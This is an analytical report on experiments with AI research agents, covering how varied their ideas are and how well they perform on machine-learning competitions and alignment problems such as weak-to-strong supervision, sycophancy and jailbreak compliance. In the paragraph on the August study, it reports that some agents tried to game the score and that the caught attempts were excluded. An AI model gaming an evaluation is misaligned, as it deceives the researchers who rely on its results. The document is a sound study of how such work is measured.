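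AI tools can also draw researchers towards neglected topics. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. This fits the role that Hao and colleagues give to data, because AlphaFold supplied information where it had been missing. Hill and Stein have so far found no similar shift in early drug development.

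## Research agents and the breadth of AI-led alignment work

Counting duplicates shows how narrow a set of research ideas is, but not whether the narrowness makes the research worse. Researchers can test this with a research agent, a language model with tools that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose its next idea. If the task has a score, they can narrow or widen the agent's ideas and see whether the score changes.

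### Varied first attempts and competition medals

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) studied this at Meta in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* They used MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine learning competitions from Kaggle. An agent wins a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. They ran six language models inside two search programs and collected about 11,000 attempts.

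The agent begins an attempt with up to five drafts, which it then debugs and improves. The team recorded what type of model each draft planned to train, such as decision trees or a convolutional network, and computed the Shannon entropy of these types. Runs with higher entropy won medals more often, with a correlation of 0.57.

That correlation is weak evidence that variety leads to more medals, because the runs form two clusters. OpenAI's o3 and its two open gpt-oss models averaged 3.5 distinct types of model in their first five drafts and won more medals than Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM, which averaged 2.8. Stronger language models may both draw on more types of model and write better code. If cluster membership explained 57% of the variance in both entropy and medals, the correlation would be 0.57 even with no relationship inside either cluster. Audran-Reiss and colleagues do not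 report separate correlations for the two clusters.

The entropy also reflects the variety of the tasks. Five drafts can have an entropy of at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, but the reported values reach about 4.5, so the measure must pool drafts from many competitions. An agent that always used one type of model for images and another for tables would seem varied even if it never considered a second approach to the same task. The average number of types per task avoids this problem, and it also rose with the medal rate.

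*FML-bench* (2025), another test of machine learning agents, gives a similar reason for caution. Among agent programs using the same language model, those that explored more varied ideas tended to do better. But variety was not decisive when the same program ran on different language models, because reasoning and coding ability also mattered.

To test for a causal effect, Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 on 22 of the competitions, ten times each. Their usual prompt encourages variety by showing the agent its earlier drafts, asking for a different approach each time, and having it start with a simple draft and make later ones more complex. In the low-variety version, they dropped the last two instructions and told the agent to propose ideas similar to its earlier drafts. The share of tasks with at most two types of model among the five drafts rose from 40% to 70%.

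The table gives the results for both search programs. Greedy search always builds on the best solution so far, while Monte Carlo tree search also returns to less explored ones.

| | Greedy, usual prompt | Greedy, low variety | Tree search, usual prompt | Tree search, low variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that won a medal | 45.5% | 38.6% | 47.0% | 38.6% |
| Attempts with a valid submission | 98% | 92% | 98% | 90% |
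| Average percentile among human entrants | 64 | 60 | 65 | 60 |

The researchers chose which prompt each agent got, so differences between language models cannot explain the drop. It is less clear which part of the prompt change caused it, because the low-variety agents also lost the advice to start with something simple. That advice could help an agent produce a working submission whether or not its ideas vary. Audran-Reiss and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt may have had side effects.

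The experiment shows that telling an agent to repeat itself hurts its performance, but not that more variety than usual would help. Changing the temperature did not affect the medal rate. That result is only weak evidence about the effect of varied ideas, since temperature seems to change wording more than content.

About half of the drop in medals came from two competitions, both on text normalisation. The low-variety agents repeatedly tried to train the same model, T5, and ran out of time. Agents with the usual prompt sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to fall back on.

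This kind of benefit is a hedge against failed implementations. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of working for the agent. Five drafts of one approach then succeed half the time, while five independent approaches give at least one success with probability $1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$. If each approach works 90% of the time, the other four can add at most ten percentage points to the success rate of the first. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect this hedge to matter less as agents get better at coding. They suggest variety will then matter more for exploring possible solutions, but their experiment could not measure that benefit separately.

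### Nine agents on one alignment problem

Two experiments from Anthropic's fellowship programme gave agents problems in alignment research. The earlier one, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, spring 2026), studied weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this problem in which a weak model stands in for the person. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and the task is to train a stronger model on those labels so that it outperforms the weak one.

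The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{true}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a$ is the strong model's accuracy after training with the method under test, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, and $a_{\text{true}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60% right and correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%, a method that reaches 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

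The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Each agent worked in its own computing environment and submitted predictions to a server that returned the score. The agents could also read each other's findings on a shared forum and reuse each other's code.

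Wen and colleagues gave each of those nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, one agent's prompt recommended interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another's recommended reweighting the training data. For comparison, the researchers ran a second team without separate directions.

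| | A different vague direction for each agent | One common prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | one team of nine agents | one team of nine agents |
| Methods over time | remained varied | narrowed quickly to a few directions |
| Final share of the gap recovered | 0.97 | almost three times the human 0.23, so just under 0.69 |

To track the variety of methods, the researchers had Claude sort every proposed idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and ensembles. At each step they computed the entropy of the families across the agents still working. Nine agents in nine families would give about 3.2 bits, and nine agents split evenly among three families would give 1.6. The maximum falls as agents finish, to 2.3 bits when five remain, so some late decline is automatic, but this does not explain the early collapse in the team with the common prompt.

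Wen and colleagues report that the agents with a common prompt concentrated on "only a few directions like self-training", in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. They give no figure for self-training's share, so accounts that say the agents converged on it go further than the paper does. Claude's ideas were also skewed towards self-training in another test, in which it wrote a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. More rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it.

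The difference in final scores is large, but it comes from one team of each kind. The nine agents in a team aren't nine independent tests, because they read one another's results. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which studies research proposals by groups of agents, likewise treats each proposal as the product of a shared history instead of an independent sample. Without repeated runs, it is unknown how much two teams with the same prompt would have differed by chance.

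Separate directions not only spread the agents out but also pass on the researchers' knowledge of which directions are worth exploring. If one direction on the list was especially good, the team could have gained from that direction alone. A third team, with all nine agents starting from that direction, would help separate the two effects.

The agents' methods carried over to other data better than to a production model. On tasks the agents had not worked on, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

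Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the research page it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so a different method reached 0.97. The researchers suspect that the signal they drew from the production model was too weak. They also concede that the agents' methods tend to exploit features specific to the data and models the agents developed them on.

### Sixteen hundred methods for ten failures

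In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Wen and Kirchner also worked on the weak-to-strong experiment, but this is a different Chen from the one who led the study of motivations and methods in research ideas. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), deception, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

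Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They shared a forum, a leaderboard and a literature survey written by other agents. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap scores 17%, although the ordinary average is 34%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero. Methods that clearly damaged general ability did not count. In this experiment and the earlier one, some agents tried to game the score, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught from the reported results.

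Chen and colleagues measured the variety of the agents' methods and found it was low for most failures. In the sycophancy runs, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a well-known 2023 paper. For power-seeking, 95% used preference training. The researchers attribute this low variety to the dominant literature on each failure. The test also limited each method to about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, which left little room for reinforcement learning. On two failures, the agents did switch from supervised fine-tuning to preference training when the latter began to score better.

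The researchers conclude that broader exploration did not go with better performance, because variety stayed roughly level or declined slightly during the runs while the best score kept rising. But a best score can never fall, so this comparison is nearly uninformative. In an appendix, they draw a more favourable conclusion about variety from the same runs, because the teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run, before most of them had settled on one approach. Large early gains would also appear if variety never changed. For example, if scores were drawn at random from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the best of $n$ would average $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.98 after 40 draws and 0.99 after 160.

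A separate experiment on jailbreaks is much better evidence, because it varied the starting points and repeated every condition seven times. Some teams received no human idea, some received one that all five agents shared, and some received a different one for each agent. All three kinds of team did about equally well, with those given no human ideas slightly ahead.

The different ideas widened the search at first. The entropy of the methods was 1.9 bits with five ideas and 1.5 bits with one shared idea, equivalent to 3.7 and 2.8 equally common families. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, entropy was near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families, for all three kinds of team.

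This seems to contradict the weak-to-strong result, but the two experiments differ. The weak-to-strong agents received vague directions, whereas the August agents received complete proposals and were told to implement them first and abandon them if something else clearly worked better. The August agents also ran on a newer model and began with a literature survey, which could have supplied the directions that the earlier agents lacked. The earlier result may also have been partly luck. The August test has more runs, but it covers one failure in one small model, and its starting variety did not last long enough to show the effect of sustained variety.

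In another test, Chen and colleagues kept the agents away from their usual choices for the whole run. They repeated the search on sycophancy and power-seeking, but let agents train only methods that a language model judged surprising given the literature. The best scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs. In a separate audit with simulated conversations, the new method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. This shows that a less conventional search can succeed, but there were too few runs to show how often it would.

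### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the ten failures. The participants had up to eight hours per idea and covered seven of the failures. The team implemented each idea as written and trained the target model with it three times. On all seven failures, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

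Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents learned from each result while the participants could not test or revise their ideas. The agents also produced about 150 scored methods per failure, compared with about four ideas from the participants. If every idea had the same chance of being the best, an agent idea would win on a given failure 97% of the time ($150/154$) and on all seven failures more than 80% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a typical agent idea is better than a typical human one. It does show that agents can try many more ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour that the researchers earned.

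The comparison covers how well the ideas scored and how novel they were, but not how much the human ideas differed from one another. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. One match cannot show whether people would have proposed a wider range of methods.

### What narrow ideation could cost alignment research

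All of these experiments gave the agents a problem and a score. Wen and colleagues want agents to take over such problems so that people have more time for vaguer and riskier work. If agents also help decide which problems to study, or propose new approaches where no score exists, a narrow range of ideas could do more damage. No study here measured that, so this concern is an extrapolation from findings on problems with scores.

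Running more copies of an agent may add few new research directions. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of parallel agents could compress months of research into hours. But when a model produces a few ideas much more often than others, new ideas arrive slowly even over thousands of draws, as the formula for distinct ideas shows. Anthropic gave each agent a different starting point to keep them from pursuing nearly identical ideas. Copies might also converge on the same view of what alignment research needs, but this is an inference from how they behaved on a single problem.

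Agents from other companies might supply the missing directions, but probably fewer than one would hope, because models overlapped so much in the studies by Jiang and colleagues and by Tang and Yang. Both Anthropic experiments used only Claude agents, so they don't measure what a mixed team would add in alignment research.

A score also ranks only the methods that somebody proposed. The August study illustrates this with an experiment that Chen and colleagues designed for a different question. They repeated the sycophancy search while forbidding certain kinds of method.

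| Methods the agents could use | Best score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, with data the agents built | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with public data only | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning plus matching the output probabilities of a teacher version of the model | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

The team with the lowest score proposed the most methods. If the agents had never thought of the other approaches, the researchers would have seen the search level off at 4.5% and could not have told from the scores that 26.4% was possible. Each row comes from a single run, but the gap between fine-tuning alone and the unrestricted search is wide. The restricted agents were forbidden to use the other approaches, so applying this result to approaches that agents overlook is an inference. In the real run, which had no restrictions, the agents did find the better approaches.

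Anthropic argues that people can counter convergence by supplying directions, even vague ones, with almost no effort. Work on product design by Terwiesch and colleagues offers some support. When a person chose the problem and a model wrote the solution, the ideas had a variety of 0.739, compared with 0.575 when an agent twice revised its own ideas to make them bolder. The jailbreak experiment suggests that varied starting points may not keep a search varied, especially when all the agents can see which method is performing best. People can also suggest only directions they have thought of, so this remedy does less to help agents find approaches that nobody has considered.

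Anthropic suggests that agents might also make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas will work, by testing a large number of ideas. Wen and colleagues go further and call it debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity". If diversity is enough, narrow ideation is a more serious problem, because the agents with a common prompt lacked diversity.

Tests can undervalue or overvalue an idea. Wen and colleagues found that research directions involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on larger ones, so a small-scale test could reject a useful idea. In the August study, a team optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data a model reads, and closed 71% of the gap. On two related unseen benchmarks, its method closed 2% of the gap on one and made results 12% worse on the other. Wen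 and colleagues therefore expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to designing evaluations.

Human researchers also cluster around similar ideas, and a fair judgement of agents should account for that. Agents that follow the dominant paper on sycophancy are doing what many researchers might do after reading it. This comparison is mostly inference, because the studies of human overlap cover other areas of research. In Zhong and colleagues' data on computer science, human papers overlapped with their nearest neighbours far less than agents' proposals did, so human clustering probably does not remove the concern about agents. Agents could also increase clustering if many laboratories relied on the same few models for ideas.

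A narrow search may be good enough when a problem is well measured. The August teams mostly settled on one kind of method for each of the ten failures, yet their leading methods beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark for every failure. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 built training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution reached 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

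The same reasoning does not cover failures that nobody yet knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, which leaves the agents nothing to optimise. Someone must first suspect that such a failure exists and devise a way to detect it, and neither experiment asked the agents to do this.
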